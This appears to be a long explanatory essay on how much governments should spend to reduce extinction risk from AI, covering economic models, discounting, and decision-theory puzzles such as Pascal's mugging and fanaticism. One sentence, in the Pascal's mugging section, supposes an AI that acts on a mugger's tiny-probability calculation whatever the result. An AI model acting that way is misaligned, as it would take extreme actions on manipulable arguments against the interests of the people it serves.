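| By 2050 | 0.03% | $1 trillion | 1.1% | $37 trillion |

If the superforecasters were right about the period to 2030, even a perfect program's effect in those years would be worth less than $4 billion to Americans. The program's effect on the risk after 2030 could still justify spending much more.

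### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to turn such values into a budget is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

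Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4% of GDP was the right amount to spend on Covid. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 4% is $3,400 per person. Under the spending rule, at $10 million per life, that was worth paying if it lowered the average person's chance of dying by at least 0.034 percentage points, or about a ninth of the 0.3% risk.

His second comparison uses the value of life directly. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, people could spread the cost over that time and pay about 5% of GDP a year. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only a little of it.

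The model adds this missing part. A person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, *c*. Consumption gives utility *u(c)*. At the end of a period of about ten years, extinction happens with probability *δ(x)*, which falls as spending rises. If the person survives, the rest of life has utility *V*, which the factor *β* discounts because it comes later. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

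u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

At the best level of spending, assuming it is above zero,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that dollar, multiplied by the value of surviving. This is the same spending rule, with utility in place of dollars.

Jones rearranges the equation to show what determines *s*, the share of income to spend:

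s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c) × c)

The first factor, *η*, is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. The second is the remaining risk. The third is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by their annual consumption, which is about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

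Jones also assumes a curve for how the risk falls with spending, since each additional dollar removes less risk. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and the parameter *ξ* is the fraction of that part that a year's GDP would eliminate. Both fractions are one half in his baseline case. Spending a year's GDP would therefore reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would reduce it to 0.625%. No amount of spending would reduce it below 0.5%.

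With these assumptions, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

| Assumption changed | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP |
| The initial risk is 0.5%. | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2%. | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk. | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk. | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk. | 12.5% |
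| A life is worth $5 million. | 8.3% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as the row for 80% shows, because less money is needed to remove most of the removable risk. In the model, the best budget is zero if spending is very ineffective, if it can remove only a tenth of the risk, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school.

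### Checking Jones's percentages

These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.33 points. That reduction is worth about $33,000, so the spending rule doesn't justify the expense.

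The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income and spending over a ten-year period, but the figure of 180 for the value of a life is in years of consumption. In ten-year units, 180 amounts to 1,800 years of consumption, or about $100 million per life. Paying the same share of income for ten years instead of one buys ten times as much protection but also costs ten times as much, and the model leaves out the added cost. The rough figure of 1.8% has the same problem because it is a share of one year's consumption, not of every year's.

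If we use $10 million throughout, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 41 cents' worth of protection, and later dollars buy less. The best budget is therefore zero in the baseline case and in most of the simulations.

Safety research may still be worth funding after this correction. If the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of protection, and the best budget would be about 8% of GDP a year for ten years. Some surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% or more, though for longer periods.

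The assumption about effectiveness matters just as much. Jones had no data for it, and he chose a figure for what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. His curve implies that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only 1.2 in 10 million, less than half the reduction needed to break even. But a small field might have cheap and important work to do first, and the first billion could then achieve many times more than the curve implies.

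We can test his recommendation of 1% of GDP without the curve. Spending $310 billion a year for ten years comes to $3.1 trillion, which breaks even if it lowers the probability of everyone's death by 0.09 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the program has to remove about an eleventh of it. That is possible, but to show it we need evidence of how much the spending would reduce the risk, and we can't get that from the value of life.

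### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also leave out future generations, but they start with a list of spending proposals, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points.

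Their calculation is deliberately cautious:

1. In such a catastrophe, at least 5 of the world's roughly 9 billion people die, so an American's chance of dying is at least 5/9. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points saves an average of 181,500 American lives.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Transportation Department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

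That is still well above $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone covers the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about the individual measures. The total is also a poor guide to spending on AI, because at most $10 billion of it is for AI safety and governance and most of the rest is for pandemics. By their cautious method, the benefits of spending $10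 billion on AI equal the cost if it lowers the risk over the decade by about 1.5 in 100,000.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't already spend this money because everyone benefits from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for one bears much of the burden and receives only a tiny part of the benefit. Countries face the same problem. A program that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

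Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to a common one from *longtermism*, the view that shaping the long-term future is a leading moral priority. In that argument, extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. They object that this reasoning would require governments to accept extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. Voters would reject such a government, so the argument can't guide a democracy.

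Shulman and Thornley also think the extra spending would achieve little, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each measure reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a monitoring network has already halved the chance that an escape causes a catastrophe, the same laboratories lower the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

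They would still let concern for the future affect the budget to the extent that citizens share it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on the refuges.

Their proposal depends on governments using the same method for catastrophes as for ordinary risks, but governments sometimes stop using it even for ordinary risks. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution.

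### When everyone is at risk at once

Economists infer the value of a statistical life from people's decisions about small risks that they mostly face alone, so it may not apply to extinction. Hammitt (2020) points out in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* that this value is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, and the changes in a pandemic are not small.

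The reliability of the standard value of a statistical life depends more on how much each person's risk changes than on how many people would die. A program that costs everyone $3 and lowers everyone's risk by 3 in 10 million is a small expense for each person, even though the event it guards against would kill everybody. At the same rate, lowering each person's risk by 1 percentage point would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than most people earn in a year, though they could pay it over decades. A 50-point reduction would be worth $5 million, which hardly anyone has. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* notes that people would be willing to pay far more than the standard rate to avoid certain or very likely death, but they still can't pay more than they own. The standard value is therefore fairly reliable for judging a research budget of a few billion dollars, but unreliable for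 judging a plan that would take a large share of national income.

It also leaves out whatever makes people dying together worse than the same number dying separately. A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects family, friends and country to carry on, and extinction would end those too. Even a catastrophe with many survivors does harm beyond the deaths. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) estimates that avoiding major pandemics is worth at least 10% of annual consumption, partly because a pandemic could also shrink the economy.

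### Discounting

Shulman and Thornley's benefit lost almost half its value in ten years at a 7% discount rate. Over longer periods, the choice of rate can determine the result. Suppose a program costs $1 billion in 2026 and prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen in 2070.

| Annual discount rate | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 in 10 million |
| 2% | 7 in 10 million |
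| 3% | 1.1 in 1 million |
| 7% | 6 in 1 million |

US guidance has recently changed between these rates. The 2003 version used 3% and 7%. According to The National Law Review, the 2023 version replaced them with 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the second half of the next century. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office withdrew the 2023 version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

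One reason for discounting is that money can be invested instead of spent now. A billion dollars at 3% would grow to about $3.7 billion by 2070 and could then save more lives. This is a good reason to postpone spending that would work equally well later, but research on controlling AI has to come before the systems it is meant to control. The other reason is that people are impatient, but many philosophers deny that impatience makes a death in 2070 less bad than one today.

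*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that ordinary discount rates are generally far higher than the yearly probability of a global catastrophe, so over thousands of years discounting outweighs the risk. The paper uses a discount rate of zero for its main results and tests others. For a catastrophe before 2070, discounting changes the required reduction by a factor of 20 at most, much less than the disagreement about the risk itself. If the value of a statistical life rises as people grow richer, the increase would offset part of the discount.

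### The benefits that safety measures delay

A grant for safety research costs roughly what the funder pays, but slowing AI development also delays whatever good AI would do. If advanced AI would eventually save 500,000 American lives a year through better medicine, delaying it by a year would result in 500,000 more deaths, or about 0.15% of the population. Leaving everything else aside, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability that all Americans die by more than 0.15 percentage points. That is about 5,000 times the reduction that justifies a $1 billion grant.

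In slides from August 2025, Jones summarized his earlier work on how large a risk people should accept to get AI at all. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how much people value getting richer when they are already well off. With *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of consumption is as valuable as the last, and people should accept a risk as high as 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, the limit drops to 2% or less. Even then, people should accept a risk of about 25% if AI would also halve the ordinary death rate, because people who don't die from AI may die of cancer instead.

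*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds a much stricter limit. In their model, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would accept a one-time extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate even a 1% risk. That figure, like Jones's $100,000, is the value of complete safety, which no real program offers.

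Someone who tolerates a high level of risk can also consistently support a large safety budget. A person who would accept a 25% risk to get AI should still pay to reduce that risk to 24% if the price is reasonable.

Safety research can delay the benefits of AI because it uses computing power that could serve customers or improve models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking that computing power from each use. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now. Taking it from research on more capable models delays everything those models would provide, so this sacrifices less only if finishing sooner would do little for customers. In one scenario, AI development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 25% chance of catastrophe. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time, and the extra safety research,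 concentrated early, lowers the chance to 14%. Gan built the scenario from judgments about the risk, so the 11-point reduction is not evidence that safety research works this well. The scenario does show that the benefits lost to safety research depend on what the computers would otherwise have done.

### Counting future generations

Jones's model can include future people by adding their welfare to the value of survival. He tried a modest version that adds one future generation as large as the present one. Each of its members counts twice as much as a person alive now, because they have a whole life ahead of them and the average American has only half of one left. This triples the value of avoiding extinction. If each present life is consistently valued at $10 million, the first dollar spent in his baseline case would then buy about $1.20 worth of protection instead of 41 cents, so some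 spending would be justified.

If humanity survives for millions of years, future people could vastly outnumber the living. Suppose their lives make extinction 10,000 times as bad as it would be if only the living counted. A $1 billion program would then break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by 3 in 100 billion, a change too small for anyone to confirm. Whether expected value should guide decisions at such small probabilities is a separate question.

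In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts expected value for the sake of argument, and accepts that future lives matter. He argues that a high risk of extinction can still make preventing it less valuable, because surviving this century is worth less if another catastrophe will probably happen in the next few centuries.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of that century and everything after it is *v/r*. That is 5*v* for a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% per century, but 500*v* for someone who puts it at 0.2%. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth 0.001 × 5*v*, or 0.005*v*, to the pessimist, and 0.5*v*, a hundred times as much, to the other person.

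Halving the risk in this century is worth 0.5*v* in both worlds. The pessimist's reduction, from 20% to 10%, is a hundred times larger than the one from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the future it protects is worth a hundred times less. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one more century, which may be large but is not astronomical.

Thorstad tests several changes to the assumptions behind this result. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century as well would still be worth only about 0.56*v*.

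The result changes greatly if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for a while and then falls permanently to 0.1%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16*v* |
| 5 centuries | 8.3*v* |
| 10 centuries | 2.8*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.4*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and the person can expect a long life afterward, it makes sense to do a lot to survive it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

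Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon, because new technology created most of the present risk and future technology will be more powerful. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, but the threats that most worry pessimists, such as AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology.

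This objection hardly affects the case based on people alive today. Most of them will die within the century, so a catastrophe in 2300 has almost no bearing on how much avoiding one now is worth to them. The objection applies mainly to the much larger values that come from counting distant generations.

Thorstad sets aside an important argument, that AI could end the dangerous period itself, for instance by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage every other risk. Bostrom gave a similar reason in 2003 for wanting superintelligence soon. Suppose we give only a 10% chance to the risk falling to 0.1% after two centuries, and otherwise expect it to stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 16*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or about 1.7*v*. That is 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%, and nearly all of the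 value comes from the 10% chance that the risk falls.

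## Deciding what to do when the probability is tiny

If extinction is 10 million times as bad when we count future generations as when we count only living people, the spending rule justifies spending $1 billion to lower its probability by 3 in 100 trillion. Many people think that reasoning which justifies spending so much on so small a chance contains a mistake. To judge whether they are right, we first need to distinguish the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that one grant averts it, because the first can be thousands or millions of times higher than the second.

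### The risk and the chance of making a difference

Suppose there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and $10 billion of safety research would lower it to 4%. If every dollar does the same amount of good, a $1 million grant pays for one ten-thousandth of the research and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. The funder can be almost sure that this grant won't be what prevents a catastrophe, even though the danger is serious.

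People often act on chances this small. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the roads per 100 million miles driven, so a ten-mile trip carries roughly a 1-in-10-million risk of death. A seat belt cuts that risk by about half. Hardly anyone thinks it irrational to wear one for a 1-in-20-million chance that it will save their life.

Voting is a closer comparison, and the EA Forum's short reference entry *Pascal's mugging* uses it for work on catastrophic risks. If a voter has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the vote is worth $3,000 to the country in expectation. Someone who drives 500,000 miles in a lifetime fastens a seat belt about 50,000 times, so the small chances add up to about 1 in 400, but a voter who takes part in 15 elections will almost certainly never decide one. The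 case for voting, like the case for a safety grant, therefore depends on either adding up chances across many people or accepting a single tiny chance of a large benefit.

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), the philosopher Petra Kosonen estimates the chance that a donation to AI safety research would prevent extinction. According to a published summary, Kosonen assumed that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years and that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. A donation of $10,000 then has a 1-in-10-billion chance of preventing extinction, and the whole $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance. That is more than 30 times the risk reduction needed for $1 billion to break even when only American lives are counted. Kosonen meant these assumptions to be cautious, but nobody has measured what $1 billion of safety research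 achieves.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the standard example of a tiny chance that seems to require too much. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

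The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the low probability may not offset the size of the threat. A common formal version of Occam's razor halves the starting probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. Since "3^^^^3" takes only a few symbols to write, the threat can grow enormously while its probability hardly falls. Yudkowsky's readers replied that paying might be just as likely to kill the people as refusing. But if the two probabilities differed even minutely, the difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 would outweigh everything else at stake. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that would act on this calculation whatever the result, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

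Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the example as a dialogue with the philosopher Blaise Pascal, using numbers that are easier to follow:

- Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him.
- The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for it.
- Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver.
- The expected gain is 100 days, less the one he gives up, or 99 days.

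In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal eventually hands over his wallet, but he first turns down an offer of money because he thinks the mugger is far less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100. If the probability falls as fast as the promised amount grows, a bigger promise is no more attractive. The mugger's claim to magic weakens this defense, since there is no obvious limit to what a magician could deliver.

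*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a blog post, criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. The criticism is fair for arguments about a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe. In the mugging, the only evidence is the mugger's word, and the mugger can claim stakes large enough to make the argument work. Forecasters who put the AI risk at 0.1% or 20% give reasons that don't depend on how many people would die.

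An argument that relies mostly on the size of the distant future is harder to tell apart from a Pascal's mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger is a stranger in a pub who wants a free pint. The mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than to magic, and to the tiny chance that an everyday action, such as buying a drink, affects it.

### The devil's trades

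Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is harder than it sounds to say that Pascal should simply ignore such chances. In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then keeps offering exchanges on similar terms.

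| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only a thousandth of its previous value. Every trade looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night.

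There are three ways to respond, and any theory that ranks uncertain prospects has to accept at least one of them:

- *Recklessness*: for any certain gain and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a very slight drop in its probability.
- *Intransitive preferences*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

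If we aren't timid, we can always find a prize large enough to make the next small drop in probability worthwhile. A finite number of such drops takes us from certainty to any probability above zero. If preferences are transitive, a tiny chance of the last prize must be better than the certainty of the first, which is recklessness.

The argument also applies to losses, which are more relevant to preventing catastrophes. Someone who is reckless about losses would accept a guaranteed huge loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one.

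Intransitive preferences can cost a person money. Someone who prefers each ticket in a series to the one before it, but prefers the first ticket to the last, would pay a little for every exchange and end up with the ticket they started with.

Beckstead and Thomas test timidity with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we raise the prize to 10,000 lives, but a winning ticket now carries a 1% chance that the machinery partly fails and saves only 999. This seems much better. Next we raise the prize to 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machinery fails. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and nobody is saved if the machinery fails. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle, because 9.9% is slightly less than 10%. But then at least one of the 1,000 changes was not an improvement, and it is hard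 to see which.

### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that any chance of a great enough value, however tiny the chance, beats a certain modest gain. Most philosophers treat fanaticism as a reason to reject any theory that implies it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept it.

In Wilkinson's main example, $2,000 can either prevent a death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research that has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. A fanatic would choose the research, even if its chance of success were 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but he doesn't trust it because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false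 match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose someone thinks a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one life for certain, but that no such chance, however many lives it offers, is better than saving 1,000 for certain. If we multiply the number of lives on both sides of the first comparison by 1,000, the ranking reverses, although the choice has the same structure. To avoid this, the person could say that a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit, however large, is never better than even a trivial benefit for certain. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities where an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

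Another argument relies on our uncertainty about events that nobody can change. Suppose we judge a choice by all the good in the history of the world, and we are very unsure how much good there was in ancient civilizations. If our uncertainty is spread evenly over a range of a million lives, saving one more life raises the chance that the total reaches a given level by about one in a million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of adding an enormous number of lives usually raises it by much more. If the uncertainty also has long enough tails, the gamble is at least as likely as saving one life to reach every level, and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better. So even people who reject fanaticism must sometimes choose the gamble, just because they are unsure about ancient history.

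Wilkinson then supposes that we could settle the uncertainty through years of research on the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who rejects fanaticism would have to choose the gamble now, even though they know they would prefer the safe option whatever the research found.

The best reply is that fanatics, too, must make choices they know they would reject if they learned more. In the *St. Petersburg game*, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the 18th century, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes *n* tosses. The chance of finishing on toss *n* is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected prize, and the total is infinite. Now imagine two separate games with prizes in lives that grow fast enough for a fanatic to value each game above any prize it could give. Before either game is played, the fanatic wouldn't give up even one life to exchange one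 game for the other. Once the first game has ended, the fanatic would give up a life to exchange its prize, whatever it is, for the second game.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that the broad principles behind Wilkinson's argument about ancient India, and behind a similar one by Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies, are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions of those principles might still support it. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories prioritize any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, over any finite benefit.

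The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny chances because people live only once and can't repeat a gamble often enough to be likely to benefit. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so fanatical gambles will eventually do more good than harm across all those choices. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes a case where they almost certainly won't. Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings an immense number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of torture. The coin is so biased that the chance of heads ever coming up in 20 million tosses is less than one in a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. Each toss still has a high expected value, so people who always maximize expected value keep accepting and almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

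Fanaticism is still hard to accept after these arguments, but they show that we can't reject it just because it is counterintuitive. To reject it, we need a rule that handles small probabilities differently, and we have to examine the drawbacks of each candidate.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Bernoulli's own solution was to treat very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen lists some of the thresholds people have proposed since:

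- *Buffon*: 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day.
- *Condorcet*: 1 in 144,768, also based on daily death rates.
- *Monton*: about 1 in 2 quadrillion, based on the chance of a fair coin landing tails at least 50 times in a row.

These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. Kosonen doubts that this suits ethical questions about which outcomes are better, though it might be acceptable for someone's private gambles. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that ignoring small probabilities is permissible rather than required, because people can't calculate with unlimited precision and any practical rule must tolerate small errors. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold. If we may ignore anything below 1 in 10,000, tolerating a small error lets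 us ignore anything below 2 in 10,000, then 3 in 10,000, and eventually everything.

Another problem is how to group outcomes. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2070 is far above Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. But if we consider each day separately, the average chance is about 3 in a million, which is below both. We could then ignore the catastrophe on every possible date while admitting that there is a 5% chance it happens on one of them. Kosonen finds no rule for how finely to divide the possibilities.

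Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called *tail discounting*, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 5% chance of extinction would still count, however finely we divided it by date. Kosonen thinks extinction would count in any case, because there is a meaningful chance of futures with more suffering than happiness, and those would rank below extinction, at the bottom.

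Different people's choices also need to be considered together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and 100,000 towns each have a cheap rocket with a 1-in-20,000 chance of deflecting it. If every town ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody launches and everyone dies. If they all launch, and the rockets succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. Kosonen therefore suggests asking whether all the people working on a problem have, between them, more than a negligible chance of solving it.

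A reader of the *Summary* objected that this conflicts with judging actions by their consequences. One town can't launch the others' rockets, so it should compare only the results of its own options. On that view, the town should launch if a 1-in-20,000 chance of saving the world is worth the price of a rocket. The objection therefore supports giving up the threshold rather than adding the rockets together.

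The simplest threshold rules also conflict with common sense. Under Buffon's rule, a free lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million is worth nothing. We can fix this by using small chances to break ties, as tail discounting does. But Kosonen shows that even the improved rules leave people open to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* instead defends thresholds by appealing to the limits of what we can know. For AI, this is the most persuasive reason to use a threshold. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, so a decision that depends on the difference has little support. This is a reason to distrust the estimate, but the estimate may be too low as well as too high, so the argument doesn't show that we should replace it with zero.

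### Limits on value

We could put a limit on the stakes instead of ignoring small probabilities, so that the mugger can't succeed by promising more. Suppose extinction, including the loss of all future generations, is at most 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. On the American figures, a $1 billion program would then have to lower the risk by at least 3 in a billion to break even, however many people might live in the future.

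If total value has an upper limit, extra lives must matter less and less as the total approaches it. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe about suffering, since another year of agony seems just as bad however much agony there has already been. A limit can also make our choices depend on distant events. If life went wonderfully in other galaxies long ago, the total might already be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

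The ordinary cost-benefit case for AI safety counts only people alive today. A catastrophe can't kill more people than there are, so the calculation doesn't need an artificial limit on the stakes, and no one can keep raising them as the mugger does.

### Why risk aversion can favor either side

Many people would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11, even though the expected number is the same. Whether this risk aversion counts against speculative safety research depends on which risk we want to avoid.

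In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, as Beckstead and Thomas explain it, people can be averse to risk by giving less weight to the chance of doing well. Suppose someone who cares about how the world turns out replaces that chance with its square, and a safety research program raises humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 95.1%. The weight on survival rises from 0.95², or 0.9025, to 0.951², or 0.9044. This increase of 0.0019 is nearly twice the 0.001 that ordinary expected value would give. Safety research then appeals to cautious people in the same way that insurance does.

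If the same person cares about the difference they make themselves, the program offers a 0.1% chance of achieving something enormous. That chance gets a weight of 0.001², or one in a million, which is a thousandth of its weight in an ordinary expected value calculation. Malaria nets then look much better because their benefit is nearly certain.

The first view seems more appropriate for a government or a charity, because the people at risk have no reason to care who saved them. Even on that view, with squared weights, risk aversion makes a small improvement in the chance of survival more valuable only if that chance is already above 50%. Buchak's theory also doesn't prevent fanaticism by itself, because a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero, however small.

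### Pulling a weak estimate toward a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a different kind of objection in his 2011 essay *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. If someone estimates that a donation would do a thousand times as much good as one to the best-known charities, the estimate may well be wrong. Karnofsky argued that we should combine the estimate with a *prior*, which is what we would expect before seeing it, and weight each by its reliability.

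Suppose that, before seeing an estimate, we expect programs to do no good on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the prior and the errors both follow the bell curve, and the estimate is *X* with a standard error of *s*, our corrected estimate should be

X / (1 + s²)

Rough estimates of very large effects usually have very large errors. If the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of 1 unit shrinks to 0.5, 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. Above 1 unit, then, a larger claimed effect gives us less reason to donate. This seems to be the right way to treat Pascal's mugger, who promises more without offering better evidence.

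However, the result depends heavily on the prior. A bell curve makes it almost impossible for any program to be 1,000 times better than a typical one, but some programs probably are. Suppose the bell curve instead applies to orders of magnitude, with a typical program doing 1 unit of good and a standard deviation of a factor of 10. If the estimate has a standard error of a factor of 100, it gets a fifth of the weight, so a claim of 1 million units shrinks to a median of about 16. Larger claims still lead to larger corrected estimates.

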